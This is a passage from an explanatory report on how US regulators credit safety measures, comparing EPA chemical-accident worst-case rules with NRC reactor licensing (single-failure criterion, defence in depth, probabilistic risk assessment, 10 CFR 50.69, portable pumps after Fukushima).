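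With that correction, the exception fits reasonably well with a principle slightly different from the official one. The EPA credits protections that don't have to do anything new once the accident starts. This principle covers dikes, walls and low stocks but not sprinklers or scrubbers. Unlike a wall, though, the filling limit works only if staff follow it every day, so it arguably deserves only partial credit. It gets full credit, although the company must record the limit and its expected effect on the quantity released.

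### The argument of 1996

The EPA received 1,220 comments while it developed the rules. Companies generally liked having Program 1, a light program for low-risk processes, but complained that few if any processes would qualify. One commenter said the worst-case scenario was unrealistic and an unreasonable test for Program 1. Others wanted the EPA to put whole groups in Program 1 automatically, such as ammonia refrigeration plants, fertiliser retailers or everyone who handled flammable substances. The EPA refused to do this. The industry itself said that a typical ammonia fertiliser retailer handled 200 tons.

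The EPA defended the harsh scenario by noting that a process in Program 1 needs no additional prevention measures. The agency thought this was "only categorically justifiable if such measures would not reduce offsite impact". If even an extreme release would reach nobody, smaller releases are unlikely to either, and nobody has to estimate how probable they are. A company can use a dike in this argument because it limits the worst release, while a scrubber changes only how often a bad release gets out.

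Some commenters proposed assigning programs based on the results of the alternative scenario, which would have let active systems lower a company's duties. The EPA replied that active mitigation includes equipment "that may fail", and that counting it would not be appropriate without a detailed review by the company and oversight by the authorities. The agency's concern was that nobody would be checking active systems closely enough to rely on them; it did not claim that they are useless.

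The EPA made a similar case against basing programs on the likelihood of a release at each site. A sound estimate would need data on equipment, maintenance and operator performance that rarely existed. Using manufacturers' failure rates would introduce errors of unknown size, and a defensible analysis could cost more than complying with the rules. Delaware had tried a simple risk-based system with fewer than 100 sites, compared with the 66,000 the EPA expected to regulate, and smaller firms there had to rely on state officials to work out which rules applied to them.

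That objection is a practical one, and it is strong for a national scheme with many small firms. French authorities do count active barriers when they decide whether to permit a plant, but they examine the company's safety report. Under the American scheme, the company does its own calculation and certifies its own eligibility for Program 1.

Crediting only passive mitigants can favour the less reliable option. A dike with a crack or an open drain may hold very little, while a scrubber that staff test every week may almost never fail. The rule also gives a company that wants to reach Program 1 a reason to spend its money on a wall, even where a scrubber would protect the neighbours better.

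On balance, the EPA's approach is better because giving a company credit for a scrubber could remove its duty to maintain it. Program 1 removes some prevention duties, including maintenance, so if a scrubber could qualify a process for Program 1, only a general legal duty to run a safe facility would still require the company to maintain the scrubber. The same problem would arise if scrubbers could lower a Seveso tier. It exists for dikes too, but a neglected dike usually decays slowly and visibly, whereas a neglected pump can look sound until someone needs it. The EPA could reduce the problem by requiring companies to keep inspecting any protection that qualified a process for Program 1.

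### The 2024 amendments and the proposed rollback

Successive administrations have disagreed about other parts of the program. The EPA added prevention and disclosure duties in 2017, removed or changed many of them in 2019, and restored many in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In February 2026 it proposed to undo much of that rule.

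The 2024 rule requires many refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse whether they could use safer technologies. The EPA proposes to keep this requirement only for newly built processes. It would also either drop the independent audits that the rule added or require them only after two accidents in five years. It also proposes to end the requirement for backup power for monitoring equipment, which is meant to guard against power loss, a typical weakness of active safeguards. The EPA estimates that companies would save about $235 million to $242 million a year.

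None of the changes the EPA lists would alter the treatment of dikes, sprinklers or filling limits in the worst case. The 2024 rule and the proposal mostly concern Programs 2 and 3, so finalising the proposal would narrow the gap between those programs and Program 1 and make credit for a dike worth somewhat less.

The comment period closed in May 2026 with about 31,000 comments, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) anticipated a final rule late in the year. In late September, the environmental law group Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, still described it as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Until the EPA issues a final rule, companies must follow the existing one, including several 2024 duties that take effect in May 2027. Even a final rule may not settle the matter,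 because industry, states or environmental groups have challenged each earlier version in court. The law firm Sidley, in its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), expects them to challenge this one too.

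## What must a reactor safety system prove before a licence can rely on it?

The EPA gives active equipment such as sprinklers and scrubbers no credit in the worst case because nobody checks it closely enough to rely on it. Nuclear regulators can't exclude active equipment in the same way. Just after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat equal to about 6% of full power, which can melt the fuel if cooling stops. In most existing plants, only pumps can keep the water flowing, so regulators give active equipment credit but require a great deal of proof that it will work.

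In the United States, the company must satisfy the NRC that the plant adequately protects the public. The NRC's *Foundation for the Adequacy of the Licensing Bases* explains that this standard does not require zero risk. The agency can impose new requirements on a licensed plant if it learns of a danger that the original review missed.

### Accidents chosen by the regulator

The traditional approach to licensing is deterministic, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how probable an event is. The NRC prescribes "design-basis accidents", such as a broken pipe, a seized pump or a dropped fuel cask, and the applicant must show by calculation that the plant would survive each one.

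*Design Requirements* (Apostolakis, 2006), a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the limits that define survival. For example, a person standing at the site boundary for the first two hours after a major accident must not receive a whole-body dose above 25 rem (250 millisieverts), roughly 80 years of natural background radiation in the United States.

In these calculations, the applicant may count only equipment that meets the NRC's standards. A reactor that fails the NRC's analysis does not get a licence, whereas a chemical company with a bad result in the EPA's worst-case analysis keeps operating but takes on more duties.

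### The layers of defence in depth

The accident analysis covers only part of a plant's protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides defence in depth into five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and equipment failures | Sound materials and generous design margins |
| 2 | Detect failures and control abnormal operation | Automatic controls that reduce power |
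| 3 | Control design-basis accidents | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Measures to protect the containment building after fuel has melted |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Evacuation |

Other lists divide the layers differently. The NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History* quotes a 1967 paper to Congress by Clifford Beck, a senior official at the NRC's predecessor. Beck described three lines of defence: high-quality design and construction, systems that keep a mishap from growing into a major accident, and systems that limit the escape of radioactive material. He put emergency cooling in the second line and had no line for evacuation. In the same paper, Beck used "defence in depth" more narrowly, for four physical barriers around the radioactive material: the ceramic fuel itself, the metal tubes that hold it (the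 cladding), the sealed cooling system and the containment building.

Drouin and colleagues' history for the NRC found that "defence in depth" was defined inconsistently, which they think is unsurprising because each author used the term to suit the document at hand. The NRC's sources agree much more closely that a plant needs several layers of protection because engineers do not know everything that can go wrong. This limits how far a regulator can let one layer replace another. A company with a very strong containment building must still install emergency cooling, because the calculation of the building's strength may be wrong.

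### One failure in the worst place

The single-failure criterion applies similar reasoning within a single layer. A safety system must still do its job after any one of its components fails. The NRC staff paper *Application of the Single Failure Criterion* (2019) quotes a 1977 staff review, which gave the criterion's aim as "promoting reliability through the enforced provision of redundancy".

Emergency cooling is the standard case. The applicant must assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks completely, spilling water from both ends. It must also assume that the plant loses outside power at the same moment and that one active component of the emergency cooling system fails in the worst possible place. Apostolakis lists the requirements the system must still meet. The cladding may not get hotter than 2,200°F (1,204°C), and no more than 17% of its thickness may oxidise. The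 reaction between hot metal and steam may produce no more than 1% of the maximum possible amount of hydrogen. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must continue for as long as the fuel needs it.

The table compares four designs for a plant that needs a certain flow of water to meet these limits. Its last column assumes that each pump fails once in 100 attempts and that the failures are independent, which is optimistic for real pumps.

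| Pumps installed | Flow left after one fails | Meets the criterion? | Flow left if one is under repair and another fails | Chance of too little flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, each supplying the whole need | 100% | Yes | 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, each supplying half | 50% | No | 0% | 1 in 50 |
| Three, each supplying the whole need | 200% | Yes | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three, each supplying half | 100% | Yes | 50% | 1 in 3,400 |

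Three half-size pumps meet the single-failure criterion with less total capacity than two full-size pumps. But they are about three times as likely to deliver too little water, because losing any two pumps is enough, and three pumps form three possible pairs while two pumps form only one.

The applicant must also count every failure that follows from the single failure, as Basic and Vrbanic (2015) explain in *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for Canada's nuclear regulator. For example, the pumps run on the plant's emergency generators after the loss of outside power. If the three half-size pumps share two generators, one generator must supply two of them, and its failure leaves only 50% of the required flow. The design then fails the test although it has a spare pump.

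The applicant must assume the single failure in addition to any damage from the accident itself. Suppose two full-size pumps each feed the reactor through their own pipe, and one of those pipes breaks. That pump's water spills onto the floor, the single failure disables the other pump, and no water reaches the fuel. A designer can solve this by adding a third pump, or by connecting each pump to several pipes and making it large enough to allow for the spillage. The applicant must also include any failure that routine tests could not reveal, since it might already exist when the accident starts.

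### Active and passive components

Nuclear engineers also distinguish active from passive components, but the 1977 review defined the terms by the kind of failure, not by whether a component needs energy. In an active failure, a component that relies on mechanical movement does not complete its job, or moves when it should not. A passive failure is a leak in a pipe or vessel, or mechanical damage that obstructs flow.

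The failure an applicant must assume depends on the phase of the accident. In the first phase, while the pumps draw fresh water from a tank, the applicant must assume the worst active failure. Later, the pumps recirculate water that has collected at the bottom of the containment building, possibly for months. For this phase, the applicant must assume either the worst active failure or one passive failure, such as a leak. A leak is unlikely on any one day, but becomes more likely the longer recirculation lasts.

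The NRC's general design criteria, which date from 1971, still listed the question of how to treat passive failures in pipes and pumps as unfinished in August 2026. The IAEA requires the designer to consider a passive component's failure unless there is high confidence that the failure is very unlikely. That seems the better default, because anyone who wants to leave out a failure has to justify doing so.

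Check valves show how hard it can be to classify a component as active or passive. A simple check valve is a flap that lets water through in only one direction. The flap moves, but the 1977 review counted its failure to move as a passive failure, apparently because plants had long used such valves and they rarely stuck. In 1994 the NRC changed this treatment for new designs that rely on weak natural forces, such as gravity, to move water. Check valves matter more in those designs, and experience suggested that they were less reliable than engineers had thought. Applicants with such designs must now treat the valves as active unless test or operating data from similar valves in similar conditions show that they are as reliable as a passive component.

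NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, used a new kind of valve in its emergency cooling system. The system has five main valves that open to let water and steam circulate. Each has a smaller block valve, which must snap shut to stop the main valve from opening too early, while the pressure is still high. NuScale argued that a block valve failing to close was a passive failure, like a stuck check valve, rather than an active one, so its accident analysis assumed that all the block valves worked.

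NRC staff disagreed. The block valve had no operating history and had undergone little testing. It had to close quickly and seal fully on the first attempt, possibly while hot water in it was flashing into steam. If a block valve failed, two main valves could open at high pressure instead of one, and the staff's calculations suggested that the fuel might then exceed its temperature limits. NuScale replied that the core would not suffer severe damage even then. The staff also said that meeting the industry's engineering codes was not enough. If it were, they reasoned, a company could argue that one well-made pump needed no spare.

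According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers*, the agency's commissioners sided with NuScale on 2 July 2019 and told the staff to review the analysis without assuming that a block valve fails to close. The staff had the better case under the 1977 policy, because the exception for check valves rested on experience that NuScale's valve did not have. NuScale's stronger argument was about the consequences of a failure, but under the criterion their severity matters only to whether the plant stays within its limits.

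### What makes a pump creditable

Before a company can include a pump in the accident analysis, it must classify the pump as safety-related. This is a legal category for equipment that the plant relies on to shut down, keep its cooling system intact or limit a radioactive release during a design-basis accident. Equipment in this category must meet strict requirements for design, manufacture and maintenance.

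Equipment that is not classed as safety-related generally earns no credit, however good it is. NuScale's batteries, for example, supplied the power that held certain small valves closed. Because the batteries were not safety-related, the company had to assume that they failed at the start of the accident, and under that assumption the block valves had to act. Leaving a protection out of the analysis can therefore change the accident being analysed, as well as the number of defences available.

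A safety-related pump also needs quality assurance, which means documented checks on the materials, the manufacturing and the people who do the work. According to one source in the NRC's history of defence in depth, "the work must be done well and then checked well". A physically identical pump without that evidence would get no credit until the company had inspected or tested it to the same standard.

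The pump must also work in the conditions the accident creates. The general design criteria in the NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* require safety equipment to tolerate the environment of an accident and to be protected from flying debris, whipping pipes and escaping fluid. A motor that runs well in a dry workshop may fail in hot steam. Manufacturers therefore test samples in simulated accident conditions, often after ageing them artificially. They also shake equipment or calculate its response to show it would survive an earthquake.

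Separation prevents one event from disabling both a pump and its spare. The NRC asks applicants to describe how they separate the components, power sources and electrical lines of the emergency cooling system. Applicants must also analyse each possible single failure, including an operator mistakenly moving an electrically operated valve to the wrong position. The plant must test its equipment regularly, because a standby pump may sit idle for years and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it would start.

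A pump that meets these conditions counts in full. The calculation applies no percentage haircut for the chance that it fails, but the single-failure criterion has a similar effect because it removes one whole component. This deduction is proportionally larger for a system with two pumps than for one with six. It is the same whether an eligible pump fails once in 20 attempts or once in 1,000.

### When a credited pump is out of service

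The accident analysis assumes that every credited pump was available when the accident began. A plant's licence keeps that assumption roughly true through limiting conditions for operation, which state how much safety equipment must be ready for use. If any of that equipment is not ready, the company must repair it within a set period, called the allowed outage time, or shut the reactor down. Under the NRC's standard conditions for Westinghouse reactors, for example, if one of a plant's two emergency cooling trains (complete sets of pumps, valves and power supplies) is out of service, the company has 72 hours to restore it. If the company misses that deadline, it has six hours to stop the nuclear reaction.

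During those 72 hours the plant does not meet the single-failure criterion. In the example with two full-size pumps, the chance that emergency cooling fails when needed rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The NRC accepts this because an accident is unlikely in any particular three days and because shutting down also has risks. According to the IAEA guidance that Basic and Vrbanic describe, the limits should reflect the spare equipment in the design, its reliability and how long it can be missing without an unacceptable increase in risk. A plant with three full-size pumps can lose one and still meet the criterion, so there is a good case for allowing it a longer repair time.

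The time limit does not help if nobody notices the failure. *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, describes several such cases. At a plant run by Entergy, a relief valve did not open in a test. Staff missed the instrument readings that showed this, and the valve stayed out of service longer than the licence allowed. At Turkey Point in Florida, one of two relief valves was out of service for 14 days and 11 hours, also well over the limit.

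A nuclear plant that stops maintaining a pump credited in its safety analysis soon loses the right to operate, but the EPA's Program 1 has no equivalent rule for dikes.

### Credit for pipes that leak before they break

Regulators sometimes grant credit years after writing a rule, once better evidence exists. Applicants once had to assume that a large pipe could snap without warning, whip around and damage nearby equipment. To limit the damage, companies installed heavy steel restraints and shields, which got in inspectors' way and exposed them to more radiation. Research later suggested that the tough steel in these pipes would almost always crack and leak long before it broke, giving operators time to shut down the reactor.

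The NRC accepted this "leak-before-break" argument for the main coolant pipes of pressurised-water reactors in 1986 and extended it to other pipes in 1987. Under the NRC's current design criteria, a plant's design may leave out the dynamic effects of a pipe break, such as whipping, if analyses approved by the agency show the probability of a rupture is "extremely low".

The NRC's review guidance turns this into a test with fixed margins. The company starts with a crack that would leak ten times as fast as the smallest leak the plant can reliably detect. It must show that the pipe would withstand a crack at least twice that long under normal loads and an earthquake. For example, if the plant can detect a leak of one gallon a minute, the company looks for the crack that would leak ten gallons a minute. If that crack is 4 inches long, the pipe must hold with an 8-inch crack. Pipes prone to corrosion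 cracking, metal fatigue or sudden surges of water do not qualify, because they might break in ways the calculation does not cover.

The credit is also narrow. A company may remove the restraints, but it must still design the emergency cooling system and the containment building for a complete break of the largest pipe. If the leak-before-break analysis is wrong, the plant still has both to deal with the lost water.

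That limit proved useful in 2000, when staff at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina found that corrosion had cracked all the way through a weld in a main coolant pipe that had this credit. The pipe leaked without breaking, as the theory predicted. But an eligibility condition can stop being true long after a regulator has checked it. The company had earned the credit partly by showing that corrosion cracking was not a concern, and the nickel alloy in the cracked weld was also in welds at many other plants.

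### Does the criterion make a plant safe?

The main criticism of the single-failure criterion is that serious accidents usually involve more than one failure. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation then cut back the emergency cooling. The equipment could have coped with the stuck valve alone. Basic and Vrbanic point out that a fire, a flood or a human action can also disable several components at once. This is called common-cause failure, and a spare pump of the same type may do little to solve it.

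The criterion also does not measure risk. Three of the four designs in the pump example meet it, but the weakest of the three is about 300 times as likely to fail as the best. The applicant gets no credit for a fourth or fifth pump, even if adding one would reduce the risk more than any other purchase.

Harsh assumptions do not always make a plant safer. Basic and Vrbanic warn that an assumption that is cautious for one system may be the opposite for another, and that too much caution can impose demands that make equipment less reliable. For example, plants had to show that their emergency diesel generators could start within seconds, because the largest pipe break was assumed to coincide with a power cut. Frequent tests of these fast starts wore the engines out.

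Defenders reply that the single-failure criterion does not depend on uncertain numbers. Apostolakis says it is meant to achieve high reliability without quantifying it, and adds that searching for the worst single failure helps engineers understand the system better. An inspector can check the result with a diagram of the pipes and cables. Nobody has to agree on whether a pump fails once in 100 attempts or once in 500, and a company would have reason to understate that rate.

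This reply is mostly right, but the criterion depends more on probability than it appears to. Under the 1977 review, applicants had to consider only components "judged to have a credible chance of failure", and could leave out some failures because the combination of events would be too unlikely. Engineers made these judgements without writing down a number, which can make them harder to challenge. The NuScale dispute was essentially about how likely a valve was to stick, although both sides argued about the meaning of "passive".

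Canada long combined the two approaches. According to *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006), designers of traditional Canadian reactors provided two sets of systems for the essential safety functions and used them to meet a numerical safety goal. The single failure criterion seems most useful in a similar role, as a minimum that every design must meet whatever its calculated risk. It is a poor guide to how much safety a company should add above that minimum.

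American regulators have considered replacing the single-failure test. In 2005, NRC staff outlined three alternatives, one of which would have dropped sufficiently unlikely failures from the analysis. The NRC's advisory committee agreed with the staff that it was too early to choose one, and in 2007 the commissioners put off new rules. But the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2020) approved a method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water that uses estimated probabilities to examine single and multiple failures together. A designer who uses this method does not need a separate single-failure test.

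The agency is now loosening other parts of the deterministic approach. In July 2026 it proposed a large revision of its licensing rules, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). A second proposal, in September, would match earthquake requirements more closely to risk (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

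In October 2026 the NRC adopted a final rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule could help with the problem NuScale faced, because a company with a new kind of valve could gather operating experience in a demonstration reactor before asking for credit in a commercial one.

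## When can a nuclear plant earn relief by calculating probabilities?

The single-failure criterion takes no account of how often a pump fails, so a company gains nothing under it by installing a more reliable one. Since the 1990s, the NRC has also allowed a company to ask for relief from a requirement if it calculates that the change would add very little to the chance of a serious accident, and if the plant would keep enough layers of protection whatever the calculation shows.

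The calculation is called a probabilistic risk assessment. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reduces it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

### A small event tree

An analyst starts with an initiating event, something that upsets the plant, and then asks whether each safeguard works. Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 100 years. Its emergency generators must then start, which they fail to do once in 100 attempts. If they fail, a steam-driven pump must keep the fuel cool, and it fails once in 20 attempts. Engineers call these last two figures probabilities of failure on demand.

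| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 | Fuel stays cool |
| Fail | Works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.000095 | Fuel stays cool |
| Fail | Fails | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

This sequence of failures would damage the reactor core about once in 200,000 years. The analyst repeats the calculation for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and other initiating events, then adds up the frequencies of all the branches that end in core damage. The sum is the plant's *core damage frequency*. A further calculation gives the *large early release frequency*, the yearly rate of accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before the authorities can protect people nearby.

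The failure chances come from operating records and from fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to its valves, power supplies and operators. Multiplying these chances is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. A flood that reached both the generators and the pump would make the last branch far more likely than the table shows.

### How regulators came to accept the numbers

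Early estimates of how often a major reactor accident would happen varied widely. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes two that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, received in the 1960s. One was no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, and the other was between once in 100 million years and once in 10 quadrillion years. The commission's staff considered both useless.

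Manufacturers also stood to gain from low estimates. General Electric claimed that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance were less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries estimated the odds at between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

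In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead a proper attempt. Nearly 60 experts worked on his *Reactor Safety Study*, which the new NRC published in 1975. Critics attacked its incomplete data, flawed calculations and misleading comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. The study regained credibility after the accident at Three Mile Island that year, because it had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident.

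In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC's commissioners called for more use of risk assessment in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. They wanted it to reduce "unnecessary conservatism" in existing rules, but also to support defence in depth. In 1998 the agency published Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a company can use a risk assessment to support a request to change its plant's licensed design or operation.

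### Five principles and a limit on added risk

The third revision of the guide, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five principles for a proposed change:

- It meets current regulations, unless the company is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It maintains sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals, which aim to keep the risk from a plant to 0.1% of the other risks people face.
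- The company monitors the effects of the change.

The numerical limits belong to the fourth principle, and a company has to meet both sets.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | The NRC's position |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk |
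| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total release frequency below 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Would not normally consider it |

If a plant's total appears to be well above the level in the middle row, the company should look for ways to reduce risk instead of adding even a little.

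The NRC concedes that it could have let companies drop any measure not needed for adequate protection of the public. It chose small steps because the calculations are uncertain and safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. It says the boundaries in the table are deliberately blurry, which gives its reviewers some discretion. They look harder at requests close to a boundary. The limits are firm for companies that have permission to approve certain changes themselves, and a company that exceeds one must go back to the NRC. This is sensible because the person applying a blurry limit should not be the one who benefits from it.

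All this depends on the quality of the company's risk assessment. Under the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, outside peer reviewers examine the basic model so the agency's staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns. The NRC also keeps its own risk models of every operating American plant.

### A request that adds 5 in 10 million

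Suppose the plant in the event tree has a total core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year. The company wants a longer repair time for the steam-driven pump. The pump would then be out of service more often, which would raise its chance of failing when needed from 5% to 5.5%. The added risk is

0.01 × 0.01 × (0.055 − 0.05) = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million a year. The plant's total rises from 3 to 3.05 in 100,000, an increase of 1.7%. The addition is half the limit in the table's first row, so the NRC would consider the request. If one core damage accident in ten led to a large early release, the release frequency would rise by 5 in 100 million, which is also half the limit.

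The company still has to satisfy the other principles. It must show, for example, that the longer repair time would not leave the plant relying too much on staff to make up for the missing pump, and it must keep track of how often the pump is unavailable. A separate NRC guide on repair times sets out further analysis for the company to do.

Twenty changes of this size would each pass the numerical test, but together they would add 1 in 100,000 and raise the plant's risk by a third. The NRC therefore expects each decision to account for the cumulative effect. A company may also bundle several changes into one request and offset an increase in risk with a reduction elsewhere. But it should not use a reduction in risk from rare events, such as earthquakes, to offset an increase from likely ones, such as a leaking steam generator tube, presumably because estimates for rare events are much less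 certain and the reduction might not be real.

### Lighter treatment for equipment that matters little

A 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets companies use risk assessment to decide how much care each piece of equipment needs. Before the rule, all safety-related equipment had to meet the same special requirements, even a valve whose failure would hardly matter. A company that chooses to use the rule needs the NRC's approval, and then sorts its equipment into four classes.

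| | Matters a lot to safety | Matters little to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1: special requirements remain | RISC-3: most special requirements end |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2: company must confirm that the equipment does what the risk assessment assumes | RISC-4: ordinary commercial standards |

The relief applies to equipment in the RISC-3 category. A company can buy a replacement valve in this category from an ordinary industrial supplier, without the nuclear paperwork that makes an identical valve much more expensive.

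Analysts sort the equipment using importance measures. One is the share of core damage frequency that comes from accidents in which the component fails. Under industry guidance, a component is important if that share exceeds 0.5%. Another is the factor by which core damage frequency would rise if the component never worked, for which the usual threshold is 2. The steam-driven pump is important by both measures. Accidents in which it fails account for 5 in a million of the plant's 30 in a million, or 17%. If it never worked, that contribution would rise to 100 in a million and the plant's total to 125 in a million, about four times the present level.

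Even when a component scores low, a panel of the plant's own experts can keep it in the higher class after considering defence in depth and any hazards that the risk assessment leaves out. The company must then test what happens if lighter treatment makes equipment less reliable. It typically multiplies the failure rates of all its RISC-3 components by three or more at once, and shows that the plant's risk still rises only slightly. This is much like a haircut in banking, because the company must discount the reliability of its equipment before it can claim the relief.

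Safety-related equipment in the lower class (RISC-3) must still be able to do its job in an accident. The company needs "reasonable confidence" of this, a looser standard than the formal qualification tests it replaces, and engineers have had to work out what it means in practice. For example, *Seismic Assessment Guidelines for Structures, Systems, and Components* (Graf, Cappa and colleagues, 2024) covers how to assess RISC-3 equipment for earthquakes. The company must also review its classification at least every second refuelling, using the plant's operating experience, and move a component back up if it proves more important than expected.

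This is one of the better designs for regulatory credit. The company has to keep the safeguard in place and working throughout, and it loses the relief if the evidence changes.

### Emergency zones sized by the calculated dose

Authorities must be ready to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles (16 kilometres) of a large American reactor. In 2023 the NRC adopted an alternative for small reactors and new designs. Their emergency zone covers the area where a person could receive more than 10 millisieverts in the 96 hours after a release, and where prompt protective measures need planning in advance. That dose is about three years of natural background radiation in the United States.

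Suppose the site fence is 400 metres from the reactor, and an applicant calculates that the dose would drop below 10 millisieverts at 300 metres. The zone then lies entirely inside the fence, so the NRC does not require a dedicated evacuation plan for the neighbours.

The test resembles the EPA's distance test for Program 1, except that the EPA does not let a company argue that the worst accident is improbable. NRC applicants consider likelihood, along with the amount of radioactive material released, the timing and the weather. Accidents that an applicant excludes as too unlikely do not enlarge the zone, so its size can depend as much on the likelihood cut-off as on the reactor.

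Supporters of the rule point out that a small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one, and that some new designs heat up so slowly that operators would have many hours to respond. Opponents argue that evacuation is the layer of protection that still helps if every calculation about the reactor is wrong, and the rule lets an applicant remove it based on a calculation. The credit seems well founded where the zone is small because the reactor holds little radioactive material, which an inspector can verify, and weaker where the zone is small only because the applicant considers a large release improbable.

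In July 2026, the NRC proposed making this kind of emergency planning available to all types of reactors (NRC, 2026).

### Portable pumps after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out the power for its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. A year later the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a similar loss of power. Their operators bought portable pumps and generators, stored them where a flood or earthquake should not damage them, and set up two national depots with more. They then asked to count this equipment in their risk assessments.

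The event tree shows why. Suppose that when the generators and the steam-driven pump have both failed, staff try to connect a portable pump and succeed nine times out of ten. The chance of core damage from a loss of outside power falls from 5 in a million a year to 5 in 10 million. The longer repair time for the steam-driven pump would then add 5 in 100 million, a tenth of what it would add without the portable pump. The portable pump would make it easier for the company to get relief for equipment that has nothing to do with Fukushima.

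The companies had a good argument in principle. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, a risk assessment should describe the plant as it is, including measures the company has taken voluntarily. A model without the portable pumps overstates the risk and may direct attention to the wrong equipment.

The "nine times out of ten" was hard to estimate. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed ways to estimate such figures, and NRC staff assessed the proposals the following year. The staff accepted that portable equipment could earn credit, but not that companies could simply use failure rates from permanently installed pumps, which plants test under stricter programmes. Existing methods for estimating human error also did not cover tasks such as towing a pump across a site littered with debris and connecting its hoses. Companies that wanted credit for such tasks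 had to submit their estimates to the NRC for review. The staff updated their assessment in 2022, after the industry had collected data on how the equipment performed.

If the portable pump worked only half the time, it would cut the frequency from 5 to 2.5 in a million, a much smaller benefit than the tenfold reduction above. The accidents that require the pump may also block roads and leave staff hurt or busy elsewhere. More generally, under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC prefers to rely on engineered systems, and a company that uses temporary equipment or manual actions to compensate for a weaker design must show that it isn't relying on them too heavily.

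### Is defence in depth a requirement or a hedge?

In the 1960s, after experts realised that a melting core might break through the containment building, General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so redundant that the containment's designers could assume it would prevent serious core damage. Clifford Beck of the Atomic Energy Commission replied that this ignored the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective", as Wellock recounts. The commission did not accept the proposal, but it did soften its containment requirements. Its 1965 draft design criteria required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

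The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent expert panel, complained in a letter to the agency's chairman about "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" that blocked changes the risk calculations supported (*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System*, 1999). Its examples included limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and proposals to match quality assurance to an item's importance. The NRC later adopted the quality assurance idea in 10 CFR 50.69.

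A paper attached to the letter describes two schools of thought on defence in depth. A *structuralist* treats it as a requirement in itself. The designer keeps asking what happens if a barrier fails, and must provide a containment and an emergency plan however unlikely they are to be needed. A *rationalist* treats it as a hedge against whatever the risk assessment leaves out or gets wrong, so the plant needs more layers where the calculation is less certain.

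In the committee's example, risk assessments relied heavily on judgement to estimate how often a fire would damage the cables of both a system and its backup, and they left out smoke damage. A rationalist would therefore require strict controls on anything that could start a fire near those cables, and barriers against smoke, but not extra layers of protection elsewhere.

The structuralist approach had kept plants safe, according to the paper, but it had also imposed unnecessary costs and missed some serious accidents. Nobody had identified one important type, in which reactor coolant escapes through a connected low-pressure system, until risk assessments revealed it. A drawback of the rationalist approach is that a plant might meet its targets without any containment if its calculated risk is low enough. The paper therefore suggested a compromise, with structuralist rules for the main layers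 of protection and rationalist ones for the details within each layer.

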